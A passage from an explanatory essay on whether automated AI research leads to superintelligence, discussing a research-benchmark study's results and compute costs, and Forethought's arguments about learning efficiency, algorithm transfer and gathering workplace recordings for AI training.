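| Goal, data and distractions | 26.99 | 50.41 | 42.39 |

About 90% of the drop in the average comes from removing the step-by-step instructions, and hardly any from removing the type of method. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is turning a method into a working procedure, not choosing the method. However, a system that can't carry out a method gains little from being told which one to use, so the small drop from removing the type of method is weak evidence that the systems choose well. The projects also have reference solutions, so the test measures how well AI finds and applies a workable method, not whether it can invent a new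 one.

Without guidance, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 40.86 at a lower computing setting, which cost about $684 per run, to 51.60 at the highest, which cost about $1,550. A company with enough money could therefore make up for some of a model's weaknesses by buying more computing, as the capability-first route requires.

The main results include no score for human scientists, so it is unclear how far a score of 51.60 is from that of a competent researcher. They also cover science in general, where AI companies have had less reason to build practice tasks than in their own field. None of the 18 systems used GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release the following month.

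### From automated research to superintelligence

Faster AI research would not necessarily produce superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making training programs more efficient, from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy. Automated researchers could become superhuman at the narrow ones without getting any better at law or medicine.

*From AGI to ASI* distinguishes between AI improving its own design, including its learning algorithm, and AI producing papers, proofs and software tools that later systems use. New tools and knowledge can make a system more capable without making it learn more efficiently. If superintelligence is defined by learning efficiency, automated researchers would have to improve the learning algorithm itself to reach it.

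Forethought expects AI systems that learn inefficiently to bring sample efficiency up to human level or beyond. They could find better ways to train models from scratch, improve in-context learning, generate practice data from a few real examples, or search for a different approach. But Forethought admits that it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training language models has improved over time. The trends used to estimate *r* mostly measure reductions in computation, so an *r* above 1 could produce models that need much less computation but still far more data than people do.

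If the researchers did find an efficient algorithm, it would probably be useful outside the data centre. Forethought points out that learning algorithms transfer between fields much better than trained networks do. AlphaZero's algorithm learned both chess and Go, although a network trained on one could not play the other. The transformer began with text but also works for images, sound and robots. But nobody has shown this kind of transfer to jobs where feedback is slow.

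The new system would still lack the practice that Reed considers essential, but Forethought thinks companies could collect it quickly. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. Businesses that didn't want to help competitors could have an AI trained on their data for their use alone. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the software explosion.

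A year seems too short for some jobs. Four months of recordings from 1,000 accountants would include many invoices but wouldn't cover any accountant's full financial year. On Forethought's account, AI could meet a learning-based definition of superintelligence when it left the data centre, but would meet a capability-based one only after learning from records like these.
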